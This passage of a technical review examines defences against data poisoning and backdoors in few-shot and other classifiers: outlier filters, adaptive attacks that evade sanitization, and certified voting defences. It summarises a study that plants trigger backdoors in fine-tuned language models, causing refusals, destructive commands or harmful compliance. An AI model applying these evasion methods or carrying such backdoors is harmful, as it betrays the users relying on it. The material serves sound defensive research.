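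$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta;\phi'),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad \phi' = f_\theta(D).$$

Adversarial querying applies the change $\delta$ to the test input $x$ and keeps the support set $D$ clean, so it trains the model against evasion. Goldblum and colleagues tested it by altering test inputs. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel cut the accuracy of ordinary ProtoNet from 70% to zero. After adversarial querying, ProtoNet scored 52% on clean test inputs and 28% on altered ones.

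Goldblum and colleagues also tried altering the support samples during training, which resembles preparing for poisoning, but they judged the result on altered test inputs, where it mostly did not help. With MAML on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, accuracy on altered test inputs was 22.6% with this extra step and 23.1% without it. On Omniglot, the extra step reduced accuracy from 95.9% to 77.7%, unless the user also altered the support samples when learning each new task. The 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks were a small exception, with 19.1% accuracy with the extra step and 17.9% without it.

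The version of adversarial training most relevant to poisoning would alter only the support samples during training and aim for high accuracy on clean test inputs. Goldblum and colleagues rejected this version as inappropriate because they wanted robustness to altered test inputs. That was sensible for their purpose, but their figures are therefore not evidence about poisoned support sets.

Adversarial querying is slow because it has to compute an attack for every rehearsal task. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) proposes training an encoder once with ordinary adversarial training, then classifying by the nearest class average. The user computes those averages from the unmodified new support set, so an altered sample shifts them just as it does in ProtoNet. The 2022 paper reports better robustness than earlier methods, but Goldblum and colleagues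 had found a similar approach less robust than adversarial querying. In their comparison using ProtoNet on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, the encoder with ordinary adversarial training scored 22% on altered test inputs, while the one trained with adversarial querying scored 28%.

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples*, replaced adversarial training with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. A teacher network first learns from ordinary images. A student with the same architecture then sees those images with the fine detail removed, and learns to give scores similar to the teacher's on the originals. The training removes more detail as the student improves. The method relies on attackers hiding their changes in fine detail, and Tan and colleagues' filters rely on roughly the same thing.

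Nayak and colleagues likewise altered the test inputs and left the support set clean. On 1-shot tasks from CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, their method raised accuracy under PGD by 60.6 percentage points over an undefended baseline. It beat adversarial querying by 12.6 points on clean test inputs and 28.2 points on altered ones, in about a fifth of the time. The student network never trained on an attack, so every attack in the test was unseen. However, Nayak and colleagues define the attack as one that fools the student network, while the final prediction is a weighted average over several filtered copies of the test input. The gain would be more convincing if the attacker had also taken the filtering into account.

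These methods might still help against some poisoning. If small changes to a picture move an encoder's feature vectors less, an exact feature collision should be harder to achieve. A network that resists evasion should also weaken the swap attack from *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, which relies on evasion images. Both guesses are plausible but need testing on poisoned support sets. Neither is a reason to expect protection from an attacker who replaces a picture with an entirely different one.

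### Removing outliers from a class of five

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and deep k-NN are general methods for cleaning a training set by removing samples with suspicious feature vectors. They were designed for classes with hundreds or thousands of samples, and the toy example gives an idea of what happens with five.

Spectral signatures relies on poisoned samples shifting the feature vectors of their class in a shared direction. For each class, the user finds the direction in which the feature vectors vary most, scores each sample by its squared distance from the class average along that direction, and discards a set number of the highest scorers. In the toy example, which has only one direction, the attacker moves the cat at 10 to 4.5. The altered cat then scores 5.76 and the clean cat at 9 scores 4.41, so the method discards the altered cat by a small margin. Without an attack,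 the cats at 6 and 10 both score 4, and a user who discards one sample per class loses a fifth of the clean data.

Real encoders return hundreds of numbers per picture, but five pictures can vary in at most four independent directions around their average. One unusual but genuine photograph may therefore determine the main direction of variation by itself, and its score will then look just like a poisoned sample's.

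Activation clustering relies on a backdoored network reaching the same label in two ways, from the real features of the class or from the trigger. The feature vectors of a poisoned class should therefore fall into two groups. The user splits every class into two clusters and suspects poisoning if one is unusually small or the two are unusually far apart. For the poisoned cats, the best split puts 4.5 and 6 in one cluster and 7, 8 and 9 in the other. The clean cats also split into clusters of two and three. The cluster centres are 2.75 apart in the poisoned class and 2.5 apart in the clean one, a small difference to act on. Removing the smaller cluster from the poisoned class would discard the clean cat at 6 along with the altered one.

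Deep k-NN suits feature collision better. It relies on a poisoned sample lying among samples with a different label, and discards any sample whose label loses a vote among its k nearest neighbours. With k = 3, the neighbours of the altered cat at 4.5 are two dogs and a cat, so the method discards it. But a sample in a class of five has at most four neighbours with its own label, so k must be small, and a few poisoned samples can then change the result of a vote. If the attacker moves the cats at 9 and 10 to 4.6, each altered cat has the other as its nearest neighbour, and its label wins the vote by two to one. The clean dog at 4 has both altered cats among its three nearest neighbours, so the method discards the dog and keeps the altered cats.

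Spectral signatures and activation clustering face a further difficulty when the encoder is frozen. They look for traces in a network that has trained on the poisoned data, which can make the network respond strongly to a trigger. A frozen encoder never trains on the support set, so the only traces they can look for are those it already produces for the altered pictures.

The closest measurement comes from Tan and colleagues, who compared their detector with isolation forest, a general outlier detector that flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. They trained isolation forest on clean images and tuned it on a mixture of clean and poisoned ones, which gave it an advantage that a real user would lack. It did well in some settings and failed in others.

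### What happened when researchers changed the conditions

Backdoor defences for ordinary supervised learning have a much longer record. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers evaluated these defences in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, almost all of them from nine leading conferences. About 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker, roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Abad and colleagues write that researchers "almost never" run such tests, which does not fit their own count. The count does not measure how hard the designers tried to break their own defences.

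Most of the testing used easy data. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues say the 73% were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a stronger claim that is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers use three datasets. The two most popular attacks date from 2017, and the newest of the top five dates from 2021. Only nine papers reported how easy the attack was to notice.

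Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defences. The paper sometimes gives the number as 15, but its 15-row list has two defences, I-BAU and BAN, in one row. Three of the defences only detect whether a model has a backdoor, and the researchers tested these separately. They tested the other 13 against five attacks, with up to 20% of the training data poisoned, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The attacked models were three convolutional networks and one vision transformer.

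Abad and colleagues describe some of the attacks as adaptive in their introduction, but all five are published attacks from 2017 to 2023, and they do not describe tuning any of them to a defence. The experiments are therefore evidence about unseen attacks at most. BadNets, which stamps a visible patch on training images and changes their labels, hardly counts as unseen, because it is one of the two attacks that designers of these defences most often test against.

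The table shows results with 5% of the training data poisoned, averaged over attacks and architectures. A good defence has a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy. Without an attack or a defence, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. A dash means the defence did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | Approach | CIFAR-100: attack success (%) | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-1K: attack success (%) | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy (%) |
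|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Distils from a fine-tuned copy | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| PDB | Plants a protective backdoor | 22.0 | 62.2 | – | – |
| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to a replaceable part | 17.9 | 53.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| CBD | Separates real features from the trigger | 13.2 | 46.4 | 58.9 | 30.5 |
| I-BAU | Unlearns trigger-like patterns | 25.9 | 38.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| MetaSift | Picks out a clean subset of the data | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 |
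| AIBD | Treats triggers like evasion attacks | 17.4 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | Removes outliers | 79.6 | 55.0 | 97.7 | 15.5 |
| Incompatibility clustering | Groups data that train well together | 80.0 | 66.7 | – | – |
| Scale-Up | Flags inputs whose label survives rescaling | 78.0 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 19.0 |
| BadExpert | Isolates the backdoor to recognise triggers | 87.9 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 76.9 |

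The averages leave out failed runs, so small differences between rows mean little, but some differences are large. NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 and left the classifier no better than guessing on ImageNet-1K. MetaSift was the only defence to succeed on ImageNet-1K, although it cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 to about 12%, even without an attack. The other two defences, ABL and Reback, both ended up with about 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1K. ABL had kept 69.7% there on clean data and lost almost all of it once 0.5% of the data were poisoned.

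Abad and colleagues tested only one of the three outlier-removal methods described above, spectral signatures. On CIFAR-100 with this defence, the attack success rate rose from 41% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned to 95% when 20% was poisoned. The defence evidently left enough poisoned images for the network to learn the trigger.

Changing the architecture also affected how well defences worked. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace held the attack success rate to about 7% with one of the convolutional networks, at 63% accuracy, but only to about 51% with the vision transformer. Most designers had developed their defences on convolutional networks. CLIP and DINOv2 both come in transformer versions, so this weakness matters to anyone who hopes to reuse such a defence with them.

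Changing the attack also changed the results. On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB cut the success rate of simpler triggers to 1% or less while keeping 60% to 70% accuracy. Narcissus, the only clean-label attack of the five, was much harder to stop. AIBD and MetaSift stopped it only by reducing accuracy to below 10%, and the best compromise was Trap and Replace, with a 22% attack success rate and 53% accuracy. The three detectors, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, recognised models with BadNets backdoors but missed those where Narcissus had succeeded. Newer attacks were not always harder to stop, though, as the older BadNets succeeded 93.8% of the time against incompatibility clustering.

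Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they accept probably made several look worse than they are. Tuning might well restore some of the lost accuracy, since a user can measure accuracy on clean images. It is less clear how a user could tune a defence against an unknown attack. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half the defences, so a single good run is weak evidence that a defence works.

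None of these experiments involved a few-shot classifier. The lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, means 250 altered images on CIFAR-100, whereas altering one image in a 25-image support set poisons 4% of it. Many of the defences retrain the network or search for a pattern shared by many poisoned images, and a user with a frozen encoder and five images per class can do neither. The finding that the defences are sensitive to the dataset probably matters most for few-shot classification, because every new task brings new classes and a very small dataset on which nobody has tested the defence.

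## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

An attacker who knows how a filter works can design poisoned samples that it will keep. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks that evade five common filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the user chose. Older attacks did much less damage.

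These were ordinary classifiers trained on thousands of samples. The evidence that defences for few-shot classifiers would fail in the same way is mostly indirect, although some of the reasoning carries over well.

### The most harmful sample that a filter accepts

In the toy example, the attacker got an altered cat past the user's filter by placing it at 4.85 instead of 4.5. A filter's accepted set is all the samples it would let through, including those nobody has tried. An attacker who knows the filter can search this set for the most harmful sample. The filter therefore protects a prediction only if no combination of accepted samples within the attacker's budget would change that prediction.

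For ProtoNet, a short calculation gives a case where this holds. Suppose the filter keeps only samples whose feature vectors lie within a distance $r$ of a fixed centre for their class, and that all the clean samples pass. The attacker can then move each feature vector by at most $2r$ without losing the sample, so altering T of the K samples in a class moves the class average by at most $2rT/K$. Samples that the filter discards cannot move it any further than that. If $d_{right}$ is the distance from the test input to the average of the correct class and $d_{wrong}$ is the distance to the nearest wrong one, then under the total budget the prediction cannot change as long as

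$$d_{wrong} - d_{right} > \frac{2rT}{K}.$$

For the dog at 4.5, the left-hand side is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. If the user knew the true centres of the two classes, 2 and 8, and kept the threshold of 2.2, the right-hand side for one altered sample would be 0.88, so no single alteration could change the answer.

The user's actual filter measures distances from the median of the samples it receives, and the attacker can move that median. Suppose the attacker alters the cat at 9, rather than the one at 10, and places it at 4.85. The median of the cats falls from 8 to 7. The clean cat at 10 is now 3 away from the median, so the filter discards it and keeps the altered one. The remaining cats average 6.46, which is 1.96 from the test input. Without a filter, an exact collision had left the cat average 2.4 away, so here the filter has helped the attacker. Tightening the filter doesn't solve the problem,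 because at every threshold above zero, the attacker can still place an altered cat that changes the answer for this test input.

Real encoders also make things harder for the user because a genuine photograph lies some distance from the centre of its class. That distance comes from many small differences, spread over hundreds of directions that mostly have nothing to do with telling cats from dogs. The filter has to allow that much distance or it will discard genuine photographs. An attacker can then move a poisoned photograph the full allowed distance in the one direction that separates cats from dogs.

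### Calculating the worst case

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out how much harm an attacker could do with poisoned samples inside the accepted set. They studied two-class linear classifiers trained on large datasets. The attacker adds poisoned samples to the clean ones, and the user discards everything outside the accepted set and trains on the rest. The attacker wants to raise the average error rather than change one prediction.

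Write $D$ for the $n$ clean samples, $\mathcal{A}$ for the accepted set, $\rho$ for the number of poisoned samples as a share of $n$, and $\theta$ for the classifier's weights. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one sample, a measure of how badly the classifier fits it, and $L$ the total loss over a set of samples. The worst case then satisfies

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{A}}\, \min_\theta\, \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D \cup D_p) \;\le\; \min_\theta \Big[\frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D) + \rho \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{A}} \ell(\theta; x, y)\Big].$$

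On the left, the attacker chooses the poisoned samples $D_p$, and the user then trains the best classifier on all the data. On the right, the attacker moves second, against a fixed classifier. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the right-hand side is an upper bound on the left. It is much easier to calculate, because the attacker does the most harm to a fixed classifier by putting every poisoned sample at the single accepted point with the largest loss.

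The algorithm alternates between finding that point and adjusting the classifier to it. Each classifier it tries gives a valid upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, and the algorithm keeps the lowest limit. The points it finds also form an actual attack, so the user can see the gap between what that attack achieves and the limit.

Steinhardt and colleagues need two assumptions to turn this into a limit on the error for new inputs. The dataset must be large enough for the loss on clean training samples to be close to the loss on new ones, and the filter's removal of clean outliers must not change the classifier much. Unlike a certified poisoning size, the guarantee limits only the average error, not the error on a particular test input, and it requires the clean data, which a user under attack does not have. They present it as a tool for people designing defences.

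The filter combines two rules. One discards samples too far from the centre of their class. The other, called the slab, uses only the distance along the line between the two class centres. The filter was tested on MNIST-1-7, which contains handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which contains feature vectors that a pre-trained network produced from photographs of dogs and fish. The table gives test error when the attacker adds 30% poisoned data.

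| Dataset | Error without an attack | Highest error from any attack tried, true centres known | Certified limit, true centres known | Error under attack, centres estimated from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% |

The filter did very well when it used the true centres. The attack's training loss nearly reached the calculated limit, so no other attack on this filter could do much better, provided the two assumptions hold.

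Real users don't know the true centres, however, and when the filter estimated them from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them. On MNIST-1-7, the attack put nearly all its poisoned samples in one place, which moved the centre of one class and rotated the line between the two centres. The slab rotated with it and then admitted points far outside the region it had accepted before. With 5% poisoned data or less, the estimated centres moved too little for this to work, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both datasets were safe.

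A filter can fail even when it uses the true class centres. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite such a filter. The classifier counts how often each of 89,527 words occurs, and most of those words have little bearing on whether a review is favourable. These words enlarge the set of points the filter accepts without moving the two classes further apart. On both text datasets, the calculated limit was far above what the attack achieved, so a stronger attack remained possible.

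### Five filters and three attacks

Koh and colleagues took up that possibility a year later, with filters that a real user could run. All five estimate what is normal from the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and each discards 5% of the samples in every class:

- The distance filter discards samples far from the average of their class.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages.
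- The loss filter trains a classifier on all the data and discards the samples it fits worst.
- The subspace filter finds the directions that account for most of the variation in the data and discards samples that lie far outside them.
- The neighbour filter discards samples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacks get past these filters in two ways. The neighbour, subspace and loss filters are sensitive to small groups of samples, so a tight cluster of poisoned samples can pass as normal. With the neighbour filter, for example, a sample surrounded by near-copies of itself has close neighbours however far the cluster is from everything else. The distance and slab filters rely on class averages, which 3% poisoned data can barely move. The set of points they accept therefore hardly changes, and the attacker can search it for the most harmful ones.

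Koh and colleagues prove that bunching the poisoned samples together does not weaken the attack for two common kinds of linear classifier with two classes. The proof requires the accepted set of each class to be convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. The attacker can then use copies of just one sample per class to produce any classifier that they could produce with many different poisoned samples. This works because poisoned samples affect the trained weights only through the sum of their gradients, and one well-placed point in a convex set can replace many.

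The three attacks differ in how they search. The influence attack follows the gradient of the test error back through training. The KKT and min-max attacks first choose a bad classifier that still fits the clean data fairly well, then look for accepted samples that would lead the user to train a similar classifier. The table gives the test error with 3% poisoned data. Because the attacker may not know which filter the user will choose, each figure is the error under the filter that limited the attack most.

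| Attack | Enron spam | IMDB reviews | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

Older attacks did much worse against the same filters. An earlier gradient attack never raised the error on Enron above 10%, even after Koh and colleagues modified it to stay inside the accepted sets of the distance and slab filters. The attack that Steinhardt and colleagues designed around those two filters reached only 10.0%, because the loss filter caught many of its samples. Attacks that only flip labels were also much weaker. Koh and colleagues call the older attacks ineffective, which is a slight overstatement because 10% is more than three times the normal error. Still, anyone who tested the filters with only those attacks would have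 estimated the worst-case error at less than half of what a better attack achieved.

Steinhardt and colleagues designed their attack with two of the filters in mind, so it was adaptive. It fell short because they did not account for a third filter. A defence can therefore survive one adaptive attack and still be weak against another.

The filters did not fail on every dataset. The influence attack had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7 and raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%. On the full ten-digit MNIST, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%. Koh and colleagues conclude that "simple data sanitization defenses fail". This is true of the two text datasets but too sweeping for the others. They suspect that the text datasets are more vulnerable because they have more dimensions and their classes are harder to separate, but leave the question open.

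A filter may be worth having even if an attacker can get past it. Without some limit on distance, an attacker could change the classifier almost at will, so the distance filter reduces the damage even on Enron. The slab filter reduced the error caused by the influence attack by another few percentage points, and the loss filter reduced it by a few points on Enron. The neighbour and subspace filters added practically nothing.

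Defenders can also object that these attackers know too much, since they see the clean training data, the test set and the user's training procedure. Koh and colleagues tested attackers who were wrong about the procedure. When the user trained with a single pass through the data or a different loss function, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the attacks stayed effective against the other four defences. Keeping the training procedure secret can therefore help, though Koh and colleagues suggest that an attacker could respond by leaving a wider safety margin. Steinhardt and colleagues consider relying on secrecy poor practice, because a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates.

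Another remedy, penalising large weights more heavily, generally increased the error under attacks on the distance filter, even though it limits how far any single sample can move the classifier. A more constrained classifier is less able to fit poisoned and clean samples at the same time, so it misclassifies more of the clean ones.

Koh and colleagues also doubt that more sophisticated outlier detectors would solve the problem. Even a perfect model of clean data would accept samples that each look plausible but together shift the average. They call provable security under a clearly defined threat model the "gold standard".

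### Choosing which samples to poison

The attacks on Enron and IMDB optimise the content of the poisoned samples. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) keep the method of poisoning a sample fixed and test how much the choice of samples matters. They studied backdoors in language models that a user fine-tunes (trains further) on a small set of examples. The choice mattered a great deal. Across three backdoors in the same model, with the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed for each, success rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

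Muhamed and colleagues cannot test every possible set, because there are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples from 900. Instead, they fine-tune the model on a few hundred randomly chosen sets, measure how well each backdoor works, and train a small model to predict the result from the text of the examples. The small model scores hundreds of thousands of new sets with little compute. The researchers then fine-tune on only the most promising sets, use the results to improve the predictions, and repeat.

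The table compares methods of choosing the set for three backdoors, with two to five poisoned examples added to 100 or 200 clean ones. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger makes the model refuse harmless requests, print a destructive computer command, or agree to harmful requests. Every method except the average in the top row gets 1,500 fine-tuning runs and keeps its best set. The influence scores estimate the effect of each example separately.

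| How the attacker chooses the set | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average result | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| At random, best of 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| By influence scores, best of 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| By learned predictions for whole sets | 72% | 92% | 67% |

Scoring examples separately falls short because they interact. For the refusal backdoor, a set built up one example at a time had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Repeating the best example four times gave 0%. In the linear classifiers of Koh and colleagues, however, copies of one sample per class are enough for the strongest attack. What makes a poisoned set effective therefore depends on the kind of model, and caution is needed in applying either result directly to another kind of classifier.

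Better-chosen poison might change which defences look best, but *Pick Your Poison* doesn't show whether it would, because Muhamed and colleagues tested no active defences. They argue that a defence tested only on poisoned sets chosen at random or by influence scores has faced an attacker "operating far below capability". That is a fair criticism of the tests, but it doesn't show that the defence would fail. Their method looks only for sets with a high success rate, and those sets might be easier for a filter to spot than random ones. The ranking could easily change if one defence stops only weak sets and another stops strong ones too, but someone would have to test the defences on both to find out.

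One experiment shows how misleading a reassuring test can be. Doubling the clean data while keeping the poisoned examples the same cut the attack's success rate to 0%, which made extra clean data look like a complete defence. But this test used a training method that processes all the data at every step. With the more usual method, which processes small batches in random order, the same data gave attack success rates of up to 71% in individual runs.

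Muhamed and colleagues estimate that such an attack costs roughly $75 to $150 in rented computing. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. With two poisoned examples and 200 fine-tuning runs through a company's interface, the refusal backdoor succeeded 72% of the time on Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, compared with an average of 16% for random sets. But the attacker does need a good idea of which model the victim will use. When Muhamed and colleagues tried their chosen sets on nine other models, the best of ten chosen sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for two of the backdoors, and on only four for the third.

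### How much of this applies to few-shot classifiers

Wang and colleagues write that empirical defences "could be broken by strong, adaptive attacks", citing earlier research. Their own experiments compare their method with other certified defences and with undefended few-shot classifiers, so they do not test how well an empirical defence for few-shot classifiers withstands an attacker who knows it.

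Of the experiments described here, the Dogfish one is probably the closest to few-shot linear probing. It also trains a linear classifier on feature vectors from a pre-trained network, but with 1,800 images instead of 25. Adding 54 poisoned samples raised the error from 1% to 8% despite the filters. Koh and colleagues let the attacker choose any feature vector, even if no picture would produce it, so the experiment does not quite test poisoned photographs.

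A few-shot classifier is easier to attack for several reasons. If one sample in a class of five is altered, the number of poisoned samples is 25% of the number of clean ones. That is far above the 3% in the experiments on Enron and IMDB, and close to the 30% at which the filter with estimated centres broke down on MNIST-1-7. The estimates would also be poor even without poisoning, since the user has only five samples from which to judge what is normal. Koh and colleagues mention that a user could compare new data with a small trusted set, but a few-shot user who had five trusted pictures per class could use those as the support set.

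The attacker in a few-shot task may also need to change only one prediction. The attacks on Enron and IMDB had to shift the classifier enough to cause errors on about a fifth of all inputs, which is much harder.

Other differences favour the defender. A good encoder separates classes well, and the filters held up best on datasets with well-separated classes. A person can also look through 25 pictures, whereas Koh and colleagues assume a dataset too large to check by hand. Their poisoned samples only have to fool automatic filters, so they might look odd to a person. A poisoned email, for instance, is a list of word counts that may not correspond to any sentence. Manual inspection helps less against a clean-label attack.

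The computation needed for an adaptive attack may not deter attackers. Fine-tuning a language model takes minutes per attempt, but rebuilding ProtoNet with a frozen encoder only requires averaging a few feature vectors again. An attacker with a copy of the encoder could test a very large number of candidate support sets against a known filter. The need for information is a more serious obstacle, because the attacker has to know or guess the encoder, the filter and the test input, and preferably the other samples in the class. That is plausible if the user publishes the method and downloads well-known images, but much less so if the user does neither.

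The argument about accepted sets also applies to the support-set detector of Tan and colleagues. It accepts every support set whose class scores stay steady when it smooths or redraws the pictures, including any whose altered pictures keep their harmful feature vectors. Its near-perfect detection scores come from attacks that were not designed to pass this test. The backdoor attack of Liu and colleagues is a little closer to an adaptive attack, because it keeps altered samples of the target class near their original feature vectors, which should also help them pass an outlier filter.

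A fair test would let the attacker do as much damage as possible while keeping the detector's total below its alarm threshold, and then measure the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier held up against several serious attempts, users would have good reason to trust the detector more, though how much more would depend on how thorough the search had been. On MNIST-1-7 with known centres, the attack's failure was close to conclusive because the calculated limit on damage was only slightly above the damage the attack did. The inequality for ProtoNet gives a similar limit for a few-shot classifier, but only if the filter measures distance from a centre that the attacker cannot move.

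## What does a certificate prove, and how does voting produce one?

A certificate proves that poisoning within a stated budget can't change a prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. One way to get a certificate is to build many small classifiers from different parts of the data and let them vote. An altered sample can then change only the votes of the classifiers that used it, so poisoning within the budget can't overturn a large enough majority.

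Suppose ten such classifiers vote on a photograph, seven for "dog" and three for "cat", and the user counts a tie as "dog". Suppose also that altering one sample can change at most one vote. Altering two samples can at worst tie the vote at five each, which still counts as "dog". It takes three to give "cat" a majority, so the prediction survives any two alterations, whatever the altered samples look like.

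### How to read a certified poisoning size

As before, $\mathcal{B}(D,T)$ is the collection of support sets that an attacker could produce from the clean set $D$. The certified poisoning size $T^*$ that a method reports for a test input may be smaller than the true maximum, because a prediction can be stable at a larger T than the method can prove. Over a test set of $t$ inputs with correct labels $y_i$, certified accuracy is

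$$\text{CA}(T) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{1}[M(x_i;D)=y_i]\cdot\mathbb{1}[T^*(x_i)\ge T].$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the bird club tests ten photographs and the classifier names eight of the birds correctly. The certified poisoning sizes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 for the correct answers, and 0 and 2 for the two mistakes. Certified accuracy is 80% at T = 0, which is the ordinary accuracy without an attack, 60% at T = 1 and 30% at T = 2. The mistake with a certified size of 2 has a certificate as strong as any correct answer's, which proves that altering two samples could not change the wrong answer, even to the correct one.

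A classifier that ignores its support set and always predicts "finch" has an unlimited certified poisoning size on every input. In a 5-way task with equally common classes, its certified accuracy is 20% at every poisoning size T. A certified accuracy near 20% is therefore worth very little, however large T is.

Accuracy under the worst attack lies between the two bounds described earlier:

$$\text{CA}(T)\;\le\;\min_{D_p\in\mathcal{B}(D,T)}\text{accuracy}(D_p)\;\le\;\text{accuracy under one tested attack}.$$

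Certified accuracy can be lower than accuracy under the worst real attack, even when every certificate is exact. This is because certified accuracy lets the attacker choose a different poisoned set for each test input, while a real attacker has to use one set for all of them. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who can make a classifier get either of two inputs wrong but never both at once. Certifying the inputs separately gives a certified accuracy of 0%, although the classifier's accuracy on the two inputs is at least 50% under any one attack.

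Joint certificates can close some of this gap. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned set can change. This number is useful for judging overall accuracy, but someone worried about an attack on one particular prediction needs the separate certificate for that prediction.

### When the support set may already be poisoned

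These definitions start from the clean support set $D$, but a user who has downloaded 25 photographs may have a poisoned set and can't compute anything from the clean one. Call the set they hold $S$, and suppose the attacker replaced at most $T$ samples of $D$ to produce it.

The certificate still works because a replacement can be undone. Putting the original samples back would turn $S$ into $D$ with at most T replacements, so $D$ belongs to $\mathcal{B}(S,T)$. If the user computes a certificate on $S$ that covers T replacements, it covers every set in that collection, including the clean one. Therefore

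$$M(x_{test};S) = M(x_{test};D).$$

The user gets the prediction that the clean set would have given, without finding the altered samples or recovering the originals. The argument also works for a per-class budget, because undoing the attack changes the same number of samples in each class. If the attacker can only add samples, undoing the attack means removing them, so the user needs a certificate that covers removals.

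A certificate of 2 on the observed set therefore means that either the clean set would have given the same answer or the attacker altered more than two samples. The certificate doesn't show which is true. An attacker who replaced most of the support set could produce a wrong answer with a large certificate, so the user needs some other reason to believe that the attacker altered no more samples than the certificate covers.

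An attacker can also shrink the certificate without changing the prediction. In the ten-vote example, the clean set gives seven votes to three and a certified poisoning size of 2. If the attacker changes one vote, the result is six to four and the size drops to 1. If the attacker changes a second vote, the result is five to five and the size drops to 0. The prediction is still "dog", but the user no longer has any assurance that the clean set would give the same prediction.

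If the clean set has a certified poisoning size of at least 2T and the attacker replaces at most T samples, the observed set still has a certified poisoning size of at least T. This is because any set within T replacements of the observed set is within 2T replacements of the clean set, so it gives the same prediction as both. The six-to-four vote shows that the observed set's certified poisoning size may be only T. This reasoning applies to the true maximum, so a method with a looser proof could report a smaller number on the observed set.

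Researchers normally compute certified accuracy from clean data. Certified accuracy at T is the share of test inputs that the classifier is guaranteed to get right even if an attacker has altered T samples. But after such an attack, the user is guaranteed to see a certificate of at least T only for inputs counted in the certified accuracy at 2T. With five samples per class, the certificate of Wang and colleagues can't exceed 2, so under attack the user can be guaranteed to see a certificate of at least T only when T = 1.

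### Votes from separate groups

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, produced a voting certificate for attackers who can insert or delete any training samples they like. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. Use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each sample into a number, to assign the sample to one of $G$ separate groups.
2. Train one classifier on each group.
3. Let the classifiers vote on the test input, and give any tie to the class with the lower number.

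Each sample's hash must depend only on that sample. Otherwise, inserting one sample could push others into new groups and change many votes. Levine and Feizi hash each image by adding up its pixel values. The proof holds even though an attacker could easily adjust an image to land in a chosen group, because it assumes that altered samples land wherever they do the most harm.

Training must also be repeatable, or a classifier might change its vote even when its group is untouched. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples before training and fix the random seed.

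Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. If the attacker inserts or deletes $r$ samples in total, at most $r$ groups change. In the worst case, each of those classifiers switches from $c$ to the same rival $c'$, so $c$ loses $r$ votes and the rival gains $r$. The prediction survives if $n_c - r$ is at least $n_{c'} + r$, or one more than that if the rival wins ties. The largest number of insertions and deletions that DPA can certify is therefore

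$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

With seven votes for "dog" and three for "cat", this gives $r^* = 2$ if dogs are class 1 and cats are class 2. If the numbering is reversed, a tie goes to "cat" and $r^*$ falls to 1.

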